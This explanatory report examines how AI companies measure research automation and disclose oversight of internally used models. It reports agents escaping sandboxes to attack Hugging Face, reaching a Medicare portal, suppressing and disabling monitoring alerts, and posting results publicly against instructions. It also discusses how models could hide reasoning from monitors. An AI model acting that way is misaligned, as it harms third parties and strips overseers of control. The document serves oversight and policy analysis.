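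Anthropic had its own models produce the ratings by examining internal records, including Slack messages and other documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. A Claude model might overrate another Claude model's work. A newer model might also apply the scale differently, which could move the index even if the work had not changed. Anthropic could guard against these problems by having people rate a random sample and by rerating old records whenever it changes the rating model.

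Written records may also overrepresent the work of agents, because an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher who has a good idea over lunch may leave no record of it.

The cut-off between levels can also exaggerate change. Suppose Claude did 45% of a typical task in February and 55% in August. If "most" means more than half, many tasks would move from AL3 to AL4 in those six months, although Claude's share of each grew only modestly. This makes forecasts from the index risky. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. He could be right, but nearly all of the rise he extrapolates happened within six months.

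### What counts as code written by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

The lower figure is the share of lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and other software generated some of the remaining lines, so people wrote less than 20% by hand.

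Anthropic has already changed how it reports this figure once. Its August Risk Report described Claude's share of merged code as a "large majority", which could mean 70% or 95%. Other people have misreported the figure. The State of AI, a website about the industry, corrects the claim that 80% of engineers had moved to AI agents, since the 80% refers to code.

Google's figure is 75% or more of its new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The same paper puts Anthropic and OpenAI in that range, but the three figures may not be comparable, because "new code" need not mean merged code. Google also writes software for maps, phones and advertising, and if its figure covers all of that, it is little evidence of how Google builds AI models.

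A share of code also doesn't measure the total amount of code. Anthropic reported in a post that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Near its start, the post instead gives 2021 to 2025 as the baseline for the 8-fold figure. These baselines differ because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025.

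### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated research intern, meeting a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system could qualify whether it completes such tasks 40% or 90% of the time.

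Most of the evidence in the post is about the use of agents, not the definition. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for less than one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly treats this ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours retrying a broken test still adds a full workday to the total.

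The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its computers. If OpenAI halved its prices, the dollar figures would halve even if use stayed the same.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's phases of research, which include deciding what to work on, building, running and analysing. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output. But that share can understate AI's influence on decisions, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for another project takes thousands of lines.

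#### How often people still step in

OpenAI's post reports that, over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. These tasks are much shorter than the few days mentioned in the definition of the intern.

An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Research often produces results that nobody can confirm for weeks, and agents may do worse on such work than on tasks whose results can be checked quickly.

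An intervention might be a researcher spotting a subtle flaw in an experiment, or typing "still broken, try again" without having read any of the code. *Comprehension Audits* points out that the intervention rate doesn't distinguish between the two, so a fall could mean that agents need less help or that people have stopped checking their work.

#### What happened when OpenAI restricted a model

OpenAI also published unusual figures on how it used its chips after it tightened security around its Astra model on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the kinds of training that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose computing power rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the other models were already using about three times as much computing power as Astra-class models.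 OpenAI had mostly switched to different models, though the first figure alone might suggest that research had slowed sharply.

### One company, three numbers

The Larkfield example shows how far these measures can diverge. As before, one of its research projects takes 50 working days, made up of four weeks of staff work and six weeks of waiting for training runs. The staff work is ten tasks that each took two days before AI.

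| Part of the project | Time without AI | Time with AI | Lines of merged code | Lines written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks that AI leads | 4 days | 1 day | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| 4 tasks on which AI collaborates | 8 days | 5 days | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 tasks with little help from AI | 8 days | 8 days | 1,000 | 0 |
| Waiting for training runs | 30 days | 30 days | None | None |
| **Whole project** | **50 days** | **44 days** | **10,000** | **7,000** |

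AI writes 70% of Larkfield's code and leads 20% of its tasks, but research goes only 14% faster (50/44 ≈ 1.14). The code share is high because the tasks that suit AI best also need the most code. The speed-up is small because AI doesn't shorten the wait and does little to speed up the four hardest tasks.

The share of work that AI leads also depends on how Larkfield weights the tasks. If it weighted them by the time its staff now spend on them, the share would be only 7%, and a task would count for less as AI got better at it.

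Each number can also change without the others. If Larkfield tells its agents to write 10,000 lines of extra automated tests, AI's share of the code rises to 85%, but projects may finish no sooner. If Larkfield buys chips that halve the waiting time, a project takes 29 days and research goes 72% faster than it originally did, although AI writes and leads as much as before.

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May and led 26% of the company's research in August. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures are compatible because they measure different things, so none can be substituted for another.

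### Does any framework require these figures?

Anthropic's policy comes closest to a promise to publish. A Risk Report must include the evidence Anthropic considered when it assessed the risk from automated research. If Anthropic relied on its index, it would have to include the index in the report or redact it. But it could rely on different evidence in the next report and leave the index out.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to publishing the results of capability evaluations for self-improvement at major deployments. These evaluations test a model, so the framework doesn't cover how many hours agents work or how often researchers correct them. Google DeepMind's framework makes no commitment about AI-written code. xAI says it may publish the share of its code that AI writes, but doesn't promise to.

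The companies have made weaker statements outside their frameworks.

| Measure | What it counts | Stated plan to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Share of AI research at each level, as its own models rate it | It will publish the measure regularly |
| Anthropic's code share | Merged production lines that it can trace to Claude | None specific to this figure |
| Google's code share | New code | None in its safety framework |
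| OpenAI's research intern | Whether a system meets a description in words | It plans to keep reporting on progress towards self-improvement |
| OpenAI's agent workdays and interventions | Agents' running time, and successful tasks in which people stepped in | The same general plan, with no promise to keep these measures |

The firmest of these is the plan to publish the index regularly, which Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026) reports. OpenAI writes that it will "evolve" its approach as its measurements improve and weigh openness against security and protecting proprietary information. According to *Comprehension Audits*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set a value for any of these measures at which it would slow down.

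A high level of automation may impress investors and alarm regulators, so it isn't obvious which results a company would want to hide. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its research intern just as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning of growing dangers and calling for a voluntary slowdown. Errors and interventions are more clearly embarrassing, so it is worth watching whether OpenAI publishes its intervention figure again.

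Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to quietly drop or redefine a measure. Anthropic plans to let several organisations embed evaluators in the company, and lists monitoring measures like these among the evaluators' tasks.

### Comparing companies and years

Anthropic and OpenAI define success differently. Anthropic counts a coding session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On this measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI counts a completed task as a success even if someone had to intervene. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, and people step in on 45 of those 80, its success rate is 80% by OpenAI's method and could be as low as 35% by Anthropic's.

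The choice of cases can matter as much as the definition. Anthropic tested whether its models could pick a better next step in a research session than the researcher had, using 129 moments deliberately chosen because the researcher was about to take a detour. Claude Mythos Preview picked a better step 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models picked a better one only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that Claude's judgement improved, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

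Comparisons over time work best when a company keeps the task fixed. Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns that neither number represents a real gain in training speed, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code was. But both models started from the same code, so the improvement between them is real.

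The automation index can't stay fixed because the work it rates keeps changing. If Claude takes over all the routine experiments and researchers start harder ones, the share of work it leads could stay at 26% while it does far more than before. Anthropic could show this growth by publishing the number of tasks at each level alongside the percentages. If it changes the scale or the rating model, it could also publish one month's result under both methods to show how much of any jump came from the new method.

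## What do companies disclose about oversight of the models they use internally?

Companies publish much more about how they monitor their internal models than about how well the monitoring works. The frameworks call for a description of the oversight and, in some cases, an argument that it is good enough. None appears to require a figure such as the share of AI-written work that a person reviews. OpenAI has volunteered some numbers since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but most are either targets or results from single incidents.

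### What the frameworks say about oversight

Anthropic's capability threshold for misaligned AI in "high-stakes settings" covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act alone and covertly well enough that they could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly inside AI companies at first, because a model there could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

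Suppose Larkfield's model grades the safety tests for the next model and marks 40 failures as passes. The mistake harms nobody until a year later, when Larkfield gives the next model access that it would have withheld if it had seen the real results.

At this threshold, Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the overall risk. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further and make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. The argument can be simple at first, for example that the models aren't capable enough. Later it would probably need to draw on code review, restricted access, monitoring, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people. The policy doesn't specify how much code people should review or how often a monitor may fail.

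A second provision, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", applies at the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of critical AI development and aims to have them by 1 January 2027. AI would search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour and training that conflicts with Claude's constitution.

Anthropic's policy calls for Risk Reports to give the status of this work and any "noteworthy findings". The next report is due by February 2027, so readers should learn then whether the logs exist. They may not learn much about what the search found, since Anthropic decides what is noteworthy. Similarly, an earlier Roadmap goal called for an internal study of how new data retention policies could improve Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic reported in April that it had completed the study, but the goal did not require it to publish the study.

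Google DeepMind's 2025 framework addressed the same danger by defining two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out what would help achieve a goal, including avoiding oversight. At level 1, a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. For this level, the framework proposed automated monitoring, for example of the model's written reasoning. At level 2, such monitoring is no longer enough, and Google DeepMind proposed only further research. It called this approach exploratory. The levels may have changed in version 3.1.

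OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for a model's ability to evade oversight. OpenAI ties its safeguards for internal models to ratings in three Tracked Categories, which cover hacking, biology and AI research. A model that is good at avoiding its monitors but unremarkable in those three areas would not trigger those safeguards.

### How OpenAI monitors its own models

OpenAI's practice goes well beyond that text. In its 18 November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

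During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes without access to the live internet. In internal deployment, staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Containment offers less protection with this access, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring.

OpenAI described its layers of monitoring on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, a second model reviews the first model's actions, and AI investigators examine the cases that look serious. People respond to the remaining alerts. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs and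 evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

This coverage is broad, but machines do almost all of the checking. If Larkfield's agents complete 100,000 sessions a week, and its automated monitors check them all and send 200 to staff, Larkfield can truthfully claim to monitor 100% of sessions even though people have looked at only 0.2% of them.

OpenAI has also published response times. In August it set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The November post added that OpenAI can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order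 to stop. That order could come up to an hour after the concern surfaces, so the 35 seconds are a small part of the delay.

OpenAI's monitoring system beat its target in an incident on 20 September. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

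OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through the new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that OpenAI would catch a repeat of the attack, but weaker evidence about other attacks, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after this one and knew what had happened.

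#### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

OpenAI has disclosed a case in which its internal oversight eventually worked. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), it reported that it had paused internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, after the model did things that tests before deployment had not predicted. For example, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it also posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

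OpenAI built new tests from these failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and restored limited access. It then replayed some of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

The post is unusually frank about particular failures, but it gives no rates. "Considerably more" could mean 60% instead of 30%, or 99% instead of 50%. The replays also varied, so the model did not always attempt the same thing again. The severity ratings are debatable too. In one "low-severity" case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing workspaces, and failed. In another, it ran a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. If these cases were rated low because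 the attempts failed, the ratings reflect luck as well as the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases recommend keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity and limiting how often models may recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, so they leave out staff's use of the finished model.

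### How far can monitors rely on a model's written reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may learn what a model is planning, which is hard to infer from individual actions. OpenAI's monitoring has relied on both this reasoning and its models' actions.

Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning may get harder. On 10 November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which examines two abilities that could make this reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first is solving problems without writing anything down, which would leave a monitor nothing to read if a model planned a theft this way. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which could allow a model to write an innocent account while doing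 something else.

The study found that as models get better at predicting text, they also perform better without written reasoning, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI therefore expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

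Pachocki and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies. A model that could hide its plans might never do so, and monitors might improve too. But the trend matters for the frameworks, because Google DeepMind's level 2 described a model that defeats this kind of monitoring, and the company had no safeguard ready for it. No framework required OpenAI to publish this result, which casts doubt on one of its main safeguards, and the company deserves credit for doing so.

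### Who learned what, and when?

The Hugging Face attack took place between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this finding on 21 July.

In its post about the long-running model, also published on 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to it. This can be true, because the attack came from models in an evaluation and the statement covered a different deployment. But a reader that day could easily have concluded that OpenAI had its internal models under control.

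The second incident took longer to discover. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, OpenAI took one to three months to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
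|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 to 13 July | June |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July | August |
| Who heard, and when | The public, from Hugging Face on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July | The Australian government, on 10 September |

No framework or AI law clearly required OpenAI to make either incident public. In its frameworks, OpenAI promises to report only to authorities, and only where the law requires it. California's definition of an incident probably excluded both cases unless the agents had deceived OpenAI, and any report would have been confidential.

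Anthropic's policy would not have produced a quick public notice either. It requires Anthropic to report noteworthy lapses in its safeguards, but generally in the next Risk Report, which can be months away. If an employee reports a breach of the policy, and the breach turns out to be real and to pose a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify its board and "may" also notify the public.

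#### OpenAI's new reporting framework

In September, after press reports of further misbehaviour by its agents, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" for standards on sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, but outsiders can hold OpenAI to it when the next incident happens.

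In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites this in a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI on 16 November, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, while telling the public it kept the tests under constant oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he is suing the company for public nuisance and unfair competition, and that he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been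 open about what happened.

OpenAI's replay somewhat supports part of the allegation, because it shows that signs of an escape were detectable in the agents' activity more than a day before the breach. It doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw and ignored those signs. The gap between 80 incidents and the six reports published in September doesn't prove concealment either, since Bonta and OpenAI may be counting different things.

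### What outsiders still can't learn

These disclosures don't show how much of OpenAI's agents' work a person has checked. The closest figure comes from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which reports that where probes act as a first screen, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity they clear for further review. Another AI system does that review. It also directly checks frontier training runs and internal Codex use, which skip the first screen. Anthropic doesn't commit to publishing the share that people review either.

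The rate at which monitors miss problems is also unknown, although checking a random sample of cleared sessions could help a company estimate it. Suppose Larkfield's first screen catches 140 real problems and clears 100,000 sessions. A closer check of a random 5% of the cleared sessions finds 3 more problems, which suggests there are about 60 among all the cleared sessions. The screen would then have missed about 60 of 200 problems, or 30%.

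With only three missed problems found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175. The estimate also excludes any problems that the closer check missed. It would still be far more informative than a statement that monitoring covers everything. OpenAI says it audits its current internal traffic, so it may have better estimates, but it does not appear to have committed to publishing them regularly.

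A count of alerts can't replace a miss rate, because it also falls if agents learn to suppress alerts.

Only a few detection times are public: 15 minutes for an incident in September, about nine days for the Hugging Face incident, and at least a month for the Medicare portal incident. They suggest that OpenAI's monitoring got much better over the summer, but the incidents are too few and too different to establish a trend. Any average would also leave out incidents that nobody has found yet, which may take the longest to detect.

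The outside assessors who started work at OpenAI in November could provide some of the missing information. According to Mowshowitz, one of the claims Apollo Research will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations assessing OpenAI seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI's staff can give its models access to Slack, so a model may be able to read internal messages that the assessors cannot. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them over time.

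Even a thorough assessment may not produce a rate of misbehaviour. In a more recent post, described in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI explains that audits in which AI agents hunt for misbehaviour depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often the same problems occur in real work. Apollo could find that a model is able to deceive its monitors without being able to tell how often it does so.

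## Which indicators of automation and oversight are missing?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects. The current frameworks appear to commit companies to publishing only two, both tests of models. Companies don't appear to publish any of the four measures that would show how much oversight people actually exercise, and they have set no limits on the figures they do publish.

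### How an oversight gap opens

Chan and colleagues propose a model in which the oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved. A third quantity, oversight capacity, is how much oversight a company could provide given its staff's understanding, time and tools, but it narrows the gap only if the company uses it.

Oversight has no unit, but hours of review can stand in for one. Suppose these are the weekly figures at Larkfield, the invented company:

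| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Demand: review that the agents' work needs | 900 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Capacity: review that staff could do | 1,000 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Achieved: review that staff did | 700 hours | 900 hours |
| **Oversight gap** | **200 hours** | **1,100 hours** |

Larkfield can truthfully announce that it reviews more of its agents' work than ever, even though its oversight gap is more than five times as large as last year. The staff it had last year could have closed the gap then, but closing it now would also require Larkfield to hire people, build better tools or give its agents less to do.

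Demand for oversight grows with the amount of work that AI produces and the mistakes it makes. It also rises if AI progress speeds up, because each decision to train a model then leads to a bigger jump in capability. It falls if AI becomes more reliable than the people it replaces.

Better tools can increase capacity. Chan and colleagues compare them to high-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software than low-level code allowed and still have it behave roughly as intended. But capacity shrinks if a company employs fewer researchers, and there is some evidence that relying on AI weakens skills. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average.

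The framework tracks changes in the demand for oversight rather than setting its absolute level, because people disagree about how much delay and expense oversight is worth. That is reasonable for following a trend, but it does not define how large a gap is too large.

### What the 14 measures would show

#### Experiments

Five of the measures come from experiments. Tests of AI research skills, such as repeating the experiments in a published paper, give early evidence of what a model could automate. Their main flaw is that they have clearer goals and take less time than real research, so a rising score shows that automation is getting closer but not how close it is.

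Controlled trials would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. If people who mainly check the AI's work improve the results, human oversight still adds something. The trials are expensive, and the outcome depends on how skilled the participants are.

Oversight red-teaming measures how often a company's monitoring catches a model that testers have told to sabotage research. It can't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to. Misalignment tests look for that tendency, but models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them.

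The last experimental measure is compute efficiency. If Larkfield needed 1,000 chips for a month to reach a certain test score last year and needs 500 now, its efficiency has doubled. This measures progress directly, but not whether AI caused it. It also doesn't measure the best score anyone can reach. The compute needed to score 50% could fall every year while the record stays at 75%.

Chan and colleagues rate tests of research skills as low in sensitivity, meaning that publishing them would reveal little that a company needs to hide. They rate the other four experiments as low to moderate. A company that sells autonomous agents might still prefer not to publish a trial in which its agents did much better with human help.

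#### Surveys

Surveys can ask staff how much time AI saves them on each kind of task. They are cheap and collect little sensitive information, and comparing teams can show whether AI helps safety researchers as much as it helps those who make models more capable. However, the answers are subjective and can miss tasks that AI has fully automated. If AI does all of Larkfield's data cleaning, researchers may stop thinking of data cleaning as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

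A separate survey would cover high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run or moving chips between teams. Whoever approves each decision would record whether AI proposed the options, whether people adopted its recommendation largely unchanged, and what oversight it received. People may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The answers would be highly sensitive because they would expose a company's strategy.

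#### Operations

Software could record how researchers divide their time, using AI to classify what is on their screens. A shift from writing code to reviewing AI-written code would be strong evidence of automation. But the software would not measure how carefully people review the code, or record any thinking they do away from their desks.

This measure has low to moderate commercial sensitivity, but it raises a privacy problem. Chan and colleagues propose reporting only averages across all researchers. That protects individuals' privacy from outsiders but not from their employer, which still has the detailed records. A company could promise not to use those records in performance reviews and delete them once it has calculated the averages.

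Defect retrospectives are a more detailed version of Larkfield's count of defects in AI-written code. Subversion counts track real attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour. Both are moderately to highly sensitive because bad results would damage confidence in the company. Subversion counts are also hard to interpret. A model that deletes a file may have misunderstood its instructions, and the most successful attempts go undetected and are not counted.

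#### Organisation

The remaining four measures describe how a company uses its people, chips and money. A fall in the number of researchers could indicate automation and would leave fewer people to oversee it. However, headcount might rise until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while they do the few things that AI can't. The headcount measure also covers variation in researchers' performance, for which salaries are one proxy, so its sensitivity is moderate to high.

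The distribution of a company's computing power shows how much goes to training, experiments, customers and the company's own agents. Companies would define these categories differently. The information is also highly sensitive, and in 2024 many developers stopped disclosing even the computing power used for a model's main training.

The capital share is the cost of computing as a percentage of all research spending. If Larkfield spends $600 million on computing for research and $200 million on everything else, its capital share is 75%. The share should rise as AI replaces labour, but it also rises when chips get more expensive. Its sensitivity is moderate.

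Permission lists set out which actions AI may take and what approval it needs, for instance to change code that customers use or to start a training run. Their sensitivity is moderate to high because they could show an attacker where controls are weak. The lists describe policy, and practice may be laxer if the person who approves training runs approves every request.

### Which measures do companies promise or publish?

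In the table, "promised" means a current framework commits a company to publishing results of this kind, even if the company chooses the test. "Published" means a company has released at least part of the measure without such a commitment. "Absent" means neither applies. The marks are based on the main publication commitments in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and on the companies' better-known disclosures. "Absent" is the least certain mark, because a figure in a long system card could have been overlooked.

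| Measure | Mark | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research skills | Promised | OpenAI must publish self-improvement evaluations at major deployments, and Anthropic must include test results in Risk Reports |
| Trials of people, AI and teams | Absent | Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with its researchers', but did not compare teams |
| Oversight red-teaming | Published | OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through its monitors, but gave no general detection rate |
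| Misalignment tests | Promised | Anthropic's Risk Reports must include alignment tests |
| Compute efficiency | Published | Anthropic's 2025 policy estimated past gains from better algorithms |
| Staff views on productivity | Published | Anthropic has reported staff surveys |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Absent | OpenAI's breakdown of agents' output doesn't identify particular decisions |
| Researchers' time | Absent | OpenAI reports how long agents run, not how people spend their time |
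| Defect retrospectives | Absent | OpenAI's intervention rate doesn't count defects |
| Subversion incidents | Published | OpenAI has reported individual incidents, but its safety frameworks promise no regular public count |
| Researchers' headcount and performance | Absent | Anthropic gave METR headcount data, but no framework promises a public figure |
| Distribution of computing power | Published | OpenAI reported how its use changed after it restricted Astra |
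| Capital share | Absent | OpenAI's figures for AI use per researcher cover only part of the cost |
| Permission lists | Published | OpenAI has described what internal models can access, but not which actions need approval |

Chan and colleagues identify four measures that can show how much oversight people achieve: a survey of high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, retrospectives on defects, and headcount. The frameworks don't commit companies to report any of them.

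Trade secrets explain only part of this pattern. OpenAI has published some information about its computing power, which is highly sensitive, but no company seems to publish how its researchers spend their time, which is less sensitive. Cost doesn't explain the pattern, because a company could work out its capital share from its existing accounts.

### One measure, worked through

Defect retrospectives come closest to measuring the oversight gap itself, but they take the most effort of the oversight measures companies could adopt. Suppose Larkfield randomly samples 1,000 AI-written code changes from spring and 1,000 from autumn. It follows each change for 90 days and records whether anyone finds a serious defect that got past review. The times in the table are medians.

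| Human review | Spring: changes | Spring: defective | Spring: time to discovery | Autumn: changes | Autumn: defective | Autumn: time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 600 | 12 (2%) | 4 days | 200 | 4 (2%) | 4 days |
| Quick look | 300 | 12 (4%) | 9 days | 300 | 12 (4%) | 9 days |
| None | 100 | 8 (8%) | 20 days | 500 | 40 (8%) | 30 days |
| **All** | **1,000** | **32 (3.2%)** | | **1,000** | **56 (5.6%)** | |

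At each level of review, the defect rate is the same in both seasons, so the agents' work doesn't seem to have got worse. The overall rate rose because half of Larkfield's changes received no human review in autumn, up from a tenth in spring, even though the need for oversight had not fallen. If the company also merged 40,000 changes in autumn, up from 10,000 in spring, the estimated number of defective changes rose from 320 to 2,240.

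If the defect rate for changes with detailed review had instead risen from 2% to 4%, that would point to rising demand, because twice as many defects would be getting past the same depth of review. The agents might be making more mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to spot.

The slower discovery of defects in unreviewed code is also a warning. A flaw that goes unnoticed for a month may end up in a trained model, and *Comprehension Audits* points out that the company may then have to retrain the model to remove it.

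If Larkfield counted autumn's defects after 30 days instead of 90, it would miss about half of those in unreviewed code, and the overall rate would appear to be no more than 3.6%. The table doesn't prove that detailed review prevents defects, because Larkfield may assign reviewers to some kinds of code and not others. The samples are also small, so with 4 defective changes out of 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

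Staff could also manipulate the measure. If they split the autumn sample into 5,000 smaller changes, the same 56 defects would give a rate of about 1.1%. Larkfield could also count defects per thousand lines, but that would reward agents for padding their code. Staff might relabel a quick look as a detailed review. Random checks by someone outside the team would make this riskier for staff, and are probably more useful than a more sophisticated formula.

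Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to collect data in a standard way, which would make the companies easier to compare. Until then, changes within one company over time are better evidence than a ranking of several companies.

### Would private reporting solve the problem of secrecy?

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and the capital share.

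Confidential reporting would address most of the objection about trade secrets. Larkfield could tell a regulator, but not its competitors, that its agents now use 40% of its chips. California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, so it could ask for figures in the same documents, though this would probably require a change in the law. However, the public would have to trust the regulator to notice problems and act on them.

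Industry totals give the public some information, but they can hide the company with the worst figure. If three companies of equal size leave 10%, 10% and 70% of their AI-written code unreviewed, the industry average is 30%. Totals also protect secrets poorly when few companies report. If only Larkfield and one competitor report, and the published total is 60,000 chips, Larkfield can subtract its own 25,000 to learn exactly how many its competitor uses.

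A better compromise might be to give the regulator each company's figures and tell the public only whether any company has passed a limit agreed in advance. Someone would still have to verify the figures, because a company that fears new rules has a reason to understate how much it has automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations corroborate what companies report.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz similarly doubts that anyone could specify a legally required risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law. A fixed set of figures is harder to game than a narrative, but only if someone can inspect the underlying records.

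### What value should trigger action?

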